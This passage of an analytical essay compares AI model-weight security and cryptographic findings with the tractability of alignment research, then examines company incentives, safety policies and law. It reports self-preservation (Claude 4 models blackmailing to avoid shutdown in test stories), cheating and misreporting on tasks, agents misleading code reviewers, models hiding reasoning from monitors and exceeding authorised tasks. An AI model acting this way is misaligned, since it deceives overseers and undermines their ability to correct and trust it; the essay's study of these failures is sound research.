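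An attack can be faster in theory but useless in practice if its advantage appears only at large sizes. In an invented example, the old attack needs 2ⁿ steps and the new one needs 2 to the power of 10 × (log₂ *n*)². The new attack is far slower at *n* = 256, where it needs 2⁶⁴⁰ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶, but far faster at *n* = 4,096, where it needs 2¹⁴⁴⁰ instead of 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the corresponding size fixed at 256 and gain strength by combining more pieces of that size. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, therefore advises people who use them to do nothing for now.

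The result still matters because CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, though it is unclear whether the improvements will make it work on the sizes in use. The attack exploits a regular structure that makes these lattices efficient. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without that structure, and some of its other results strengthen the case for using such lattices. CIRG recommends standardising a wider range of schemes, even if they are slower.

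| Finding in 2026 | What it weakens | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| RSA records | Keys of about 1,024 bits or fewer | Longer keys |
| Attack on HAWK | A proposed signature scheme that no production system uses | Repair the proposal or drop it |
| Attack on shortened AES | A version of a common cipher with fewer rounds of scrambling | None needed yet |
| Unpublished weaknesses | Probably 256-bit elliptic curves | Replace them with post-quantum schemes |
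| Quantum attack on structured lattices | Much larger lattices than the standards use | Strongest settings, combined schemes and more variety |

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported the attacks on HAWK and AES in July.

Responding to these findings doesn't require new science yet. A practical attack on structured lattices would force another migration, to less efficient schemes that cryptographers already know. New science would become necessary if attacks also reached unstructured lattices and the other post-quantum families, because no trusted scheme would be left to move to. That looks unlikely at present, but the evidence consists of failed attempts to break these schemes, and such attempts are improving quickly.

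Until then, developers can combine two schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. The SL5 draft pairs encryption devices from different manufacturers for the same reason. Developers can also build systems in which one scheme is easy to replace with another.

Replacing a cryptographic scheme involves the same steps as patching and is slowest at the same step. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own migration in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned. The US government has moved its deadline for federal systems from 2035 to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*), and the NSA has asked operators to identify equipment they cannot update. Even a finished migration protects only new messages. The NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later, and nobody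 can re-encrypt the copies they hold.

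## How tractability compares with alignment research

Most software flaws, and most of the weaknesses AI has found in encryption, already have a remedy, and the hard part is getting everyone to install it. Ladish thought alignment was different because it still lacked a remedy. That was a reasonable description in February 2024, but researchers have since learned to reduce several kinds of misbehaviour and have published enough figures to compare alignment with security more closely.

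Six criteria help show how tractable a problem is: whether people can state the goal clearly, how much earlier work they can build on, whether a test can show failure, whether a test can show success, whether solutions keep working as models become more capable, and how much progress extra money and people bring.

### The goal and earlier work

A security engineer can write a rule such as "at most one megabit per second may leave this enclave", and anyone with a meter can check whether a network complies. Alignment has no requirement that precise. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a January 2025 essay by a Harvard professor, makes one of the more practical attempts at one. It proposes that where a written specification is clear, a model should follow it exactly, and elsewhere the model should do what a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable. Developers can work towards that, but "reasonable"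 is much less precise than a bandwidth limit. The essay also acknowledges that nobody knows how to make a model comply reliably when an adversary writes part of its input.

Security goals also become vague when they depend on what people intend. In June, experts disagreed about whether getting Fable 5 to find software flaws counted as a jailbreak.

Security has far more earlier work to draw on than alignment research does. Only five of the 38 ways RAND lists to get at model weights are specific to AI. *Security Mindset*, by a practitioner who has attacked and defended computer systems since 2000, describes a search for fixes that make it impossible for a programmer to introduce a given kind of flaw. The practitioner found such fixes for roughly 80% of the flaws in web applications. But even a known fix can go unused. One client's web pages let outsiders plant scripts year after year because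 the client kept writing filters against the examples in the previous year's report instead of changing how the pages handled outside text.

Most of the training methods that alignment researchers use are less than ten years old. Many reduce misbehaviour, but none rules out a whole kind of misbehaviour the way the best web security fixes rule out a kind of flaw.

### Tests that show failure

Security and alignment research are both good at finding failures. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports both kinds of failure as percentages. When people made a single attempt to get help with biological weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, they succeeded 2.9% of the time, which is a security failure. The model also cheated in 0.8% of runs on ordinary tasks, which is an alignment failure.

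*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the cheating test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using. Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%.

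These differences are large enough to guide a buyer, and they suggest that developers can reduce cheating. Even at the lowest rate, though, an agent would cheat about eight times in a thousand tasks. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July were less encouraging, as all five frontier models cheated on hacking tasks and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

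The jailbreak tests have one advantage over the cheating test, because their attacks come from people trying to break the models. In Gray Swan's latest public competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts. The cheating test can only catch cheating in situations that somebody at Gray Swan thought of.

### Tests that show success

Neither field can prove by testing that a system will never fail. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its failure rate may still be as high as about 3/*n*, since a system with that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing them all. After 1,000 clean tests, the rate could still be about one in 333. This limit holds only for situations like those tested. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, noting that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across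 settings.

Security engineers can sometimes avoid this problem by relying on how a system is built. A hardware cap on outgoing data limits how much thieves can take, even if they use methods nobody has imagined, and a proof about a program covers every possible input. Testers can also simulate a successful break-in and start testing from there.

Nobody can do the equivalent for a model's aims, because there is no agreed statement to prove and a tester cannot adopt those aims to see how the model would act on them. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, as Anthropic's newer models did when the company replayed its July incident.

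However, security has the same testing problem as alignment when it depends on a model's behaviour, for example when developers train an agent to ignore planted instructions.

Developers can also spoil an alignment test by training for it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a failure Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional story to avoid being shut down. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three kinds of story, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Then they trained copies of the model on different data.

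| Extra training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| A model resists temptations much like those in the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons for resisting | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| A model advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The obvious remedy, training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation, did little. Adding reasons for that behaviour helped much more. In the most efficient data, the user rather than an AI agent faced the dilemma, and the model only gave advice.

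The advice data also did best in a separate, broader audit of the model's behaviour, where training on near-copies of the test had much less effect. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on near-copies risky because it can raise the test score without improving the model much, and developers then lose a way of noticing the problem. The client who filtered last year's attacks made a similar mistake, but a correct fix was available, and an expert could have confirmed it by reading the code. Nobody can yet read a model's weights and confirm that it has learned the principle as well as the examples. Kutasov and colleagues say that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

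Imperfect alignment tests can still stop the release of a bad model. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI takes failed tests seriously, but little evidence about the models that passed.

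### When models become more capable

A hardware cap on outgoing data works just as well on a more capable model. Other security measures become less effective over time, as this year's software flaws and weakened encryption show, but engineers usually know what to replace them with.

The blackmail in Claude 4 models shows how alignment training can become inadequate when models are used in new ways. According to Kutasov and colleagues, almost all the safety training for those models consisted of ordinary chats, which had been enough while people mostly chatted with the models, but not once the models began to act through tools. The later methods have remained effective so far. Their effect persisted through further reinforcement learning in a smaller model, and Anthropic has used them in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. However, the team has no systematic evidence on how the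 methods will work in more capable models.

Monitoring is also becoming harder. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This could undermine one of OpenAI's main fixes after the Hugging Face break-in, which relies on other models to read its agents' reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is responding with tools that inspect the numbers a model computes internally.

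Lindsey also wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice data, which came from the same company seven months earlier, if that data was an unusually good choice among many. Its effect depended heavily on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without that step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19% instead of about 1%. Although developers can evidently find training that generalises well, they cannot yet predict which training will.

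### What money and people can buy

Extra money now speeds up some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten alignment failures in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Public tests already measure these failures, which include deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and posted the result for the others to use.

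Each method's score depended on three to five tests. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect result the method had closed:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

Chen and colleagues then took the geometric mean of the fractions. Because this multiplies the fractions together, a method that closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scored zero. This discouraged agents from improving results on one test at the expense of the rest. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

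The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and methods chosen with the help of that test still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Using diverse tests mattered, because agents that optimised for a single test did not find a method that generalised.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. But the researchers could not see how their ideas performed and improve them, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the result as a direct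 comparison.

They also tried the method on a model closer to a product. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to write training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same automated audit that produced these scores, so the gap may be larger on other measures.

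Money helps much less when no test can score the work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge which of two safety research proposals is better. Experienced researchers rated proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and rated the proposals again. Before the discussions, their preferences agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the raters felt confident and saw a clear difference, and estimated human agreement on these at 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal the researchers preferred 60% of the time. A model that only guessed would score between about 40% and 60% on 92 pairs 95% of the time, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

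The 53% figure may matter more than the models' scores. If experienced researchers often disagree about which project is promising, a funder who doubles the budget cannot be confident of doubling the progress. Security projects are easier to judge, since someone can test the result by attacking it.

Yet spending on security has been slow to improve protection, judging by how gradually the leading companies have moved up RAND's security levels. Chips, buildings and vetted staff take time to put in place even with a large budget. Money now produces results faster in the measurable part of alignment research.

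### Who thinks which problem is easier

Not all Anthropic researchers share Ladish's view that alignment needs new fundamental science. *Putting up Bumpers*, an Anthropic essay about early AI systems with roughly human-level expertise, argues that developers can probably align such systems with existing methods and a lot of trial and error. In this approach, a developer trains a model and checks it with half a dozen or more largely independent methods. If there is a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, goes back to an earlier stage and trains again, repeating this until the warnings stop. The developer also keeps monitoring the model after release.

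The essay's author thinks a theory that predicts whether training will succeed cannot be developed in the short term, and so plans to work without one. This makes alignment look a lot like engineering, but the author compares it to today's machine learning rather than to aerospace, where engineers understand much better why their designs work.

The weakness of the plan is that a model may pass because it evades the checks. Suppose each round of training produces a misaligned model with probability *m*, the checks miss such a model with probability *e*, and a well-aligned model always passes. If the rounds are independent, the chance that the first model to pass is misaligned is

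*me* / (*me* + 1 − *m*).

If checks miss 5% of misaligned models, the chance that a model which passes them is misaligned is 0.6% when training goes wrong one time in ten, but 31% when it goes wrong nine times in ten. The same checks can be reassuring or nearly useless, depending on how hard alignment is. A developer whose models keep failing has reason to suspect that its training usually goes wrong. The calculation is optimistic, because each round of retraining may favour models that are better at evading the checks.

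The author expects the approach to start failing for systems that reason much better than people. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) likewise considers most current models well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

Some of RAND's experts and the commenter who answered Ladish and Heim in 2022 think no defence can hold against the strongest states. If they are right, the top level of security may be harder to achieve than aligning human-level systems.

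Much of the disagreement disappears when one compares similarly ambitious tasks. Stopping criminals from stealing weights and reducing a kind of cheating that can be measured are both tractable, and developers have made progress on both. For the hardest tasks, Ladish's ranking still looks right. Nevo could list the buildings, chips and legal powers needed for protection against the strongest states, but nobody can list what it would take to align a system that understands its tests better than the people who wrote them.

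### Do the lessons of computer security carry over?

*Security Mindset* describes software security as far easier than alignment but still unsolved. If anyone who found a flaw could claim a million dollars, few programs of any size would last a year without a claim. The paper predicts that an AI system will have every failure its designers did not deliberately prevent, and recommends that alignment researchers imagine failures as a security engineer imagines attacks.

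Critics of this approach object that a security engineer faces an intelligent opponent and a researcher training a model usually does not. One hole makes a defence bad because attackers will look for it, but a training method may be good if it works in nearly all cases. The critics also point out that models trained on large amounts of text have become better at inferring what people want from a few examples.

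Defenders of the comparison accept that training is not hostile, but they argue that it selects for whatever scores well and may produce a model that looks for weaknesses. They conclude that researchers need a security engineer's suspicion when choosing what to reward. Both sides agree that a misaligned model is an opponent, but they disagree about how often ordinary training will produce one.

Recent evidence supports each side in part. Kutasov and colleagues improved a model's actions by training it to give good advice, and they met no resistance during the training. But OpenAI unintentionally rewarded its agents for shortcuts in the months before the Hugging Face break-in. Checking a reward for such shortcuts takes little effort compared with the harm they can lead to, so the security habit seems worth having even if the critics are right about training.

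*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* draws a more modest lesson from computer security. It predicts that no single brilliant idea will make AI safe and recommends several layers of defence, with more emphasis on detecting trouble than on preventing it, because an attacker has to succeed only once to get a forbidden answer but has to escape detection with every question to stay unnoticed. This lesson depends less on whether training produces hostile models, because detection also helps against careless ones.

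### Why each field needs the other

Alignment is of little use to a developer whose model weights are stolen, because a thief can cheaply strip out the safety training, as Ladish's group did with Llama 2. The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that this will stay cheap, since if 2,400 examples can make a model behave much better, a thief may not need many more to make it behave worse. The policy researcher Miles Brundage also warns of tampering, arguing in *Why Security Comes First* that nobody can make a technology controllable while outsiders are free to interfere with it or poison its data.

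Alignment research also depends on security. The automated researchers' results are meaningful only if the agents did not see the test questions, so Chen and colleagues used the operating system to block access to the hidden test. A second model reviewed the agents' code before it ran. These precautions were necessary because 39 of the 1,601 attempts involved cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a lucky score, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more determined to cheat might tamper with the scoring.

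Security depends on alignment because a misaligned model inside a company has an employee's access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's test incidents in July and August to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: the models reasoned toward the conclusion that suited them, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Disconnecting the network would have prevented the July break-ins. But in the UK institute's test, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so the outcome depended much more on the model's behavior.

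Security can compensate for poor alignment better than alignment can compensate for poor security. A developer can limit the damage from a misaligned model by locking it in an isolated network, though this also gives up most of the model's benefit. Alignment offers no comparable protection once the weights are stolen, because the thief can undo it.

### How to divide the effort

Even if security is more tractable than alignment, it shouldn't necessarily receive more money. Suppose another $100 million would lower either the chance of a disastrous theft from 10% to 8% or the chance of a disaster caused by a misaligned model from 10% to 9%. Security is then twice as tractable. But if the misalignment disaster would be three times as bad as the theft, the money does more good in alignment. Past spending matters too, because the first $100 million spent on a problem usually achieves more than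 the tenth.

Brundage would put security first for a different reason, which is that it takes longer. AI models can help make their successors safer, but they can't quickly build data centres or grant security clearances. He also thinks companies have weaker reasons to invest in security than in safety, at least at the standard he considers necessary. He would still prefer to work on both at once.

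Chen and colleagues' results support the first half of that argument for measurable failures. Baig and colleagues' results count against extending it to the rest of alignment, since models cannot yet tell a good research proposal from a bad one. Where people cannot judge the work well either, an automated researcher's mistakes may go unnoticed. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* adds that there will be no convenient pause between the arrival of expert automated researchers and the widespread use of powerful agents. Using those researchers' discoveries will also require monitoring systems and other infrastructure that developers have to build beforehand.

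These arguments favour starting now on the work that takes longest, which includes chips that protect weights, secure buildings and vetted staff in security, and questions with no agreed test in alignment, such as how to tell whether a model has learned a principle or only behaves well when observed. Automated researchers can take over much of the work on failures that can be measured for a few dollars an hour, and developers can install ordinary security controls without waiting for either field. Few people can switch between designing chips and studying how models generalise, so the two efforts compete mainly for money, computing power and the attention of company leaders.

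## Incentives of the companies that build frontier models

Frontier developers have a financial reason to pay for secure chips, guarded buildings and vetted staff. Model weights are expensive to produce, and a competitor that steals them can sell a similar service without paying for the research. Anthropic has raised $141 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's October filing to sell shares to the public. Investors who put in that much presumably want the weights, the company's main asset, to be protected.

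Companies have acted on this interest. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish recalled that in 2022 he was one of two people on Anthropic's security team, both part-time. Two years later the team had a few dozen people. Gekker and colleagues think private investment alone could take developers to SL3 in about a year and to SL4 in two to three years. The slow progress since 2024 suggests this estimate is optimistic, or that the companies have invested less than they could. Ladish argued only that the companies' incentive to protect weights would run out before SL5, the level meant to stop the strongest states.

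### A programme worth buying that nobody buys

Suppose a security programme costs $2 billion and lowers the chance that thieves steal a company's weights by 30 percentage points (all figures here are illustrative). If a theft would cost the company $5 billion, the programme saves it 0.3 × $5 billion, or $1.5 billion, on average. That is less than the programme costs, so a company that considers only its own finances will not buy it. If the same theft would cost society as a whole $50 billion, for instance through cyberattacks carried out with the stolen model, the programme saves society $15 billion on average, far more than it costs. The $45 billion that falls on outsiders is an externality, a cost borne by people who had no part in the decision.

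In this case, a small incentive would persuade the company to buy the programme. The company would do so if someone paid it a little over $500 million, or if courts made it bear another $1.7 billion of the damage, which is less than 4% of what outsiders lose. It would also buy the programme without an incentive if it expected to lose $10 billion itself, so its decision depends heavily on a figure that companies have to guess.

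The gap widens as protection improves. Suppose a second programme costs $8 billion and lowers the chance of theft by another 20 percentage points. It saves society $10 billion but the company only $1 billion, so the company would need an outside incentive worth $7 billion to break even. Gekker and colleagues expect each layer of security on the way to SL5 to cost much more than the last, with most of the benefit going to the public.

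Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds on hand at $131 billion. The $2 billion for the first programme is about 1.5% of that, so lack of money does not explain why a company would refuse it.

### Guessing the price of SL5

Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of the total budget of an AI company or division, but said he did not have a well-calibrated estimate.

Two later figures allow a rough check of Ladish's guess. Nevo put full-scale SL5 data centres at tens of billions of dollars, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If the data centres cost $40 billion, that would be 5% of the commitments. The comparison is loose, because the commitments presumably run over several years and Nevo's figure is for sites the government would own. But it suggests that concrete and shielding alone would not consume a third of a developer's budget.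 If Ladish's guess is about right, most of the burden must come from something else, most likely slower research.

### Rivals who spend less move faster

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, gave his own views on it in a February 2026 forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He thinks Anthropic could not protect its weights from state-backed attackers within about two years unless it paused development, possibly for years, or put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. The measures against the best-resourced states seem to him incompatible, in the near term, with developing AI quickly.

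Speed matters more to these companies than to most. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models improve their successors, and the company tells investors in a filing that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company also warns in the filing that models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

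Delay can easily cost more than the equipment. If the $2 billion programme also delays the company's next model by a month, and competitors take $1 billion of business in that month, the total cost is $3 billion. The company would then have to expect a $10 billion loss from theft before the programme paid for itself. If all its competitors had to adopt the same programme, they would all be a month late and much less business would change hands, so security would cost each company less.

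It also makes the spending more useful. Suppose three companies have equally capable models and thieves have an independent 30% chance of stealing each one. The chance that they get at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If one company makes its weights impossible to steal, the chance falls only to 51%, because the thieves can still try the other two. Society's risk has fallen by about 15 points rather than 30, so the company's $2 billion in the earlier example would prevent about $7 billion of damage rather than $15 billion. If all three do the same, the risk disappears. Ladish called this a tragedy of the commons because the companies that pay for security fall behind, and even if a few pay anyway, some probably won't.

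Karnofsky doubts that the race is a coordination problem at all, because some companies close behind the leaders would welcome a rival's pause as a chance to overtake it. He works for one of the leading companies, which benefits from the conclusion that it should not slow down alone. If he is right about the followers, though, a voluntary agreement among developers would fail, and only a rule binding all of them could work.

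### Security that nobody can see

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones will not pay extra for a good one, so its owner has little reason to sell it. Similarly, an AI company's customers cannot tell whether it is at SL2 or SL4, so they won't pay more for SL4. Most customers also have little reason to ask who could copy the weights, because their concern is their own data.

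Outsiders could better judge a company's security if it showed them its defences, but every detail it publishes may also help an attacker. Anthropic promised to publish a fuller list of its security measures once RAND's report on weight theft came out. RAND published it in May 2024, but a commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong post from later that year, noted that the list had never followed. Anthropic's 2026 risk report describes ten controls, but in August the company blacked out caveats about six of them. Anthropic also disputes a low rating that the *Financial Times* reported in December, and customers cannot tell whether the rating was fair.

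Theft often goes unnoticed because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. Suppose a company faces a 30% chance of theft every year and detects one theft in ten. It will discover a theft about once every 33 years, so its managers could spend their whole careers believing that their defences were adequate. Car makers, by contrast, learn from crashes, as do their insurers and customers. Ladish said in 2024 that he expected state attackers had already stolen weights or other crucial secrets. If he was right, the companies concerned have had no chance to learn from it.

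Secrecy also weakens a company's incentive to look for intrusions. A company that spends more on detection will find more break-ins and may have to announce them, while a competitor that searches less carefully can honestly report that it found none. Public reporting rules help only if someone outside the company also checks how carefully it searches.

### Where experts would start

For *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), Gekker and colleagues asked experts which projects would do most for the field. They drew up about 60 possible projects from five interviews. Fourteen people at a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society, added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers counted the serious attempts already under way.

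The researchers converted the five ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a top rating counted ten times as much as the next one down. They calculated cost-effectiveness as

average importance / (average effort × (existing attempts + 1)).

The table lists the ten most important projects. The categories are approximate, because permission rules for agents need software as well as policy, and confidential computing still needs some research.

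| Project | Kind | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage | Policy | 46.9 | 0.18 |
| Sharing of intelligence and incident reports* | Institutions | 46.8 | 0.14 |
| Permission frameworks for agents | Engineering | 46.0 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | Engineering | 42.7 | 0.02 |
| AI that writes more secure code | Research | 41.0 | 0.12 |
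| Public-private partnerships | Institutions | 38.5 | 0.17 |
| Protocols for auditing companies and systems | Institutions | 36.8 | 1.74 |
| A tamper-proof module for weights | Engineering | 35.5 | 0.03 |
| Formal proofs of security properties | Research | 35.2 | 0.03 |
| Risk management framework for agents | Institutions | 33.1 | 0.84 |

*This entry merges three projects. The scores belong to the highest-rated one, in which the government shares intelligence about threats with developers.

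On this sorting, five of the ten projects are matters of policy or institutions, three of engineering and two of research. That fits Ladish's account, in which people mostly know what to build but lack a reason to build it. The exact order of the projects means little. If two of the 14 participants changed a rating from 4 to 5, a project's score would rise by almost 13 points, nearly the gap between first and tenth place.

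Some of the paper's authors stand to profit from the list. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits AI developers and was Anthropic's partner in the tests that broke into real systems. Lahav and Nevo founded Irregular and own part of it, and Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Everett Smith co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents. The paper discloses that adopting its proposals on audits and partnerships could bring Irregular business, and that adopting those on permissions, risk management and proofs could do the same for Watertight AI. Together, these proposals make up five of the ten projects in the table. RAND had reviewers without such interests check whether the authors' interests had influenced the recommendations.

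The deterrence strategy is harder to explain by commercial interest. The US government would decide in advance how to respond to the theft of model weights, perhaps with sanctions, and tell other states enough about its plans to discourage them. This could lower the chance of an attack without costing a developer anything. The strategy depends on someone noticing the theft and the government identifying the thief. The government usually can identify the thief after a major operation, but it finds it harder to prove this publicly.

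Auditing protocols would directly address the problem of invisible security, and they scored by far the best of the ten on cost-effectiveness. Confidential computing and the weight module scored low partly because they are hard and expensive. A company that prioritized measures by security per unit of effort would adopt both late, although SL5 requires confidential computing and may well require the weight module.

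### Promises that companies make to themselves

Developers have tried to bind themselves with written safety policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have adopted similar ones. Later versions of Anthropic's policy show what happens to such commitments when they conflict with the company's commercial interests.

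Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safety and security measures that kept risks acceptable. But it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the threats it had to protect against. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic announced that same month that it had put ASL-3 in place.

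Anthropic argued that the change did not matter much, since people seeking a weapon were more likely to use a jailbreak than a stolen model, and few employees could steal the weights. Karnofsky gives a more practical reason. Some staff had thought the standard required protection against skilled employees with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Both explanations may be true, but Anthropic still met its standard partly by making it easier.

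Version 3.0, in February 2026, loosened the policy further. Anthropic no longer implied that it would stop if it could not keep risks acceptable, and it changed SL4 from something it expected of itself into a recommendation for the whole industry. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic kept every protection it already had. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, still separates recommendations for the industry from the company's own promises. It recommends that developers reach roughly SL4 once AI dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research projects on security, which it said in April it had launched, and complete logs of its critical development work.

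In November 2026 Anthropic announced in an amended share filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. If the December rating of SL3 or just below is right, the company is at least a full level short of what it thinks the industry needs at this stage.

Anthropic does promise more in some situations, depending on its competitors. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match them or wait until it can. Neither promise applies in a close race with competitors whose security is poor or unknown, which is roughly the present situation. If a competitor introduces a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant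 effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic now promises a good argument and decides for itself what counts as one. Williams and Freund were also worried at first, but came to think that admitting a constraint is better than leaving a promise in place that nobody will honour. They doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and point to a clause in the old policy that let it relax its standards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. They are more concerned that other companies will copy the looser promises without the new public reports that came with them.

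Karnofsky offers a less obvious argument for the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to slow down or stop if it had declared that a model crossed a dangerous threshold. He felt enormous pressure to find that models had not crossed it, although he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. A strict promise can make a company less honest about risk, because the people who measure the danger would also face the consequences of finding it.

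He also thinks the policy worked when its goals were achievable. It gave staff across the company a shared public target for ASL-3, and missing it would have been embarrassing. But it also led them to concentrate on a few prominent measures, above all the cap on outgoing data, and they may have neglected the many small repairs that protect against ordinary intruders.

No outsider can make Anthropic keep these commitments. A third party reviews the company about once a year, but only to check whether it followed its procedures. Anthropic has to let an outside expert review a risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out a lot of important information. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, can also ask for an outside review, which may stay private. Outside reviews should become more likely, because Anthropic defines "highly capable" by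 the threshold it has now declared met.

### What the law requires

Laws could set the common requirement that voluntary policies lack, but so far they mostly require companies to write such policies down. Karnofsky observes that regulators find it much easier to require what developers already do than what nobody does yet, and that no regulation has come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections.

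The European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice must state which attackers their defences should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and then implement suitable defences. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, enough to change the decision in the example above. But "adequate" is vague, and a company at SL3 could argue that it complies.

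California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company keeps insiders and outsiders from altering or copying unreleased weights. Companies must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, or 0.05% of the cost of the $2 billion programme. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

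Neither state requires a particular security level. A company that promises SL4 but reaches only SL3 may break the law, while one that promises SL2 and delivers it does not. Such laws make published promises more reliable, but they also give companies a reason to promise less.

The US federal framework of June 2026 is voluntary. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, it would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Officials can use that access to learn what a model can do, but not how well the company guards the weights. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what else the government asks of developers.

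Belfield (2024) proposed a stronger means of enforcement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Developers would tell the government how they protect a training run and its weights, the standards would become stricter as models became more capable, and a company that refused to take part could not accumulate the advanced chips it needs. A developer can pay a $1 million fine and carry on, but it cannot train a frontier model without chips. Such a rule would also be easier to enforce than most because few companies make the most advanced chips.

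### Public money and liability

A government can also pay for part of the security. Gekker and colleagues suggest direct funding for shared facilities, tax relief, and contracts that go only to companies verified at a given security level. The Department of Energy could provide secure computing sites, since its laboratories already guard nuclear material.

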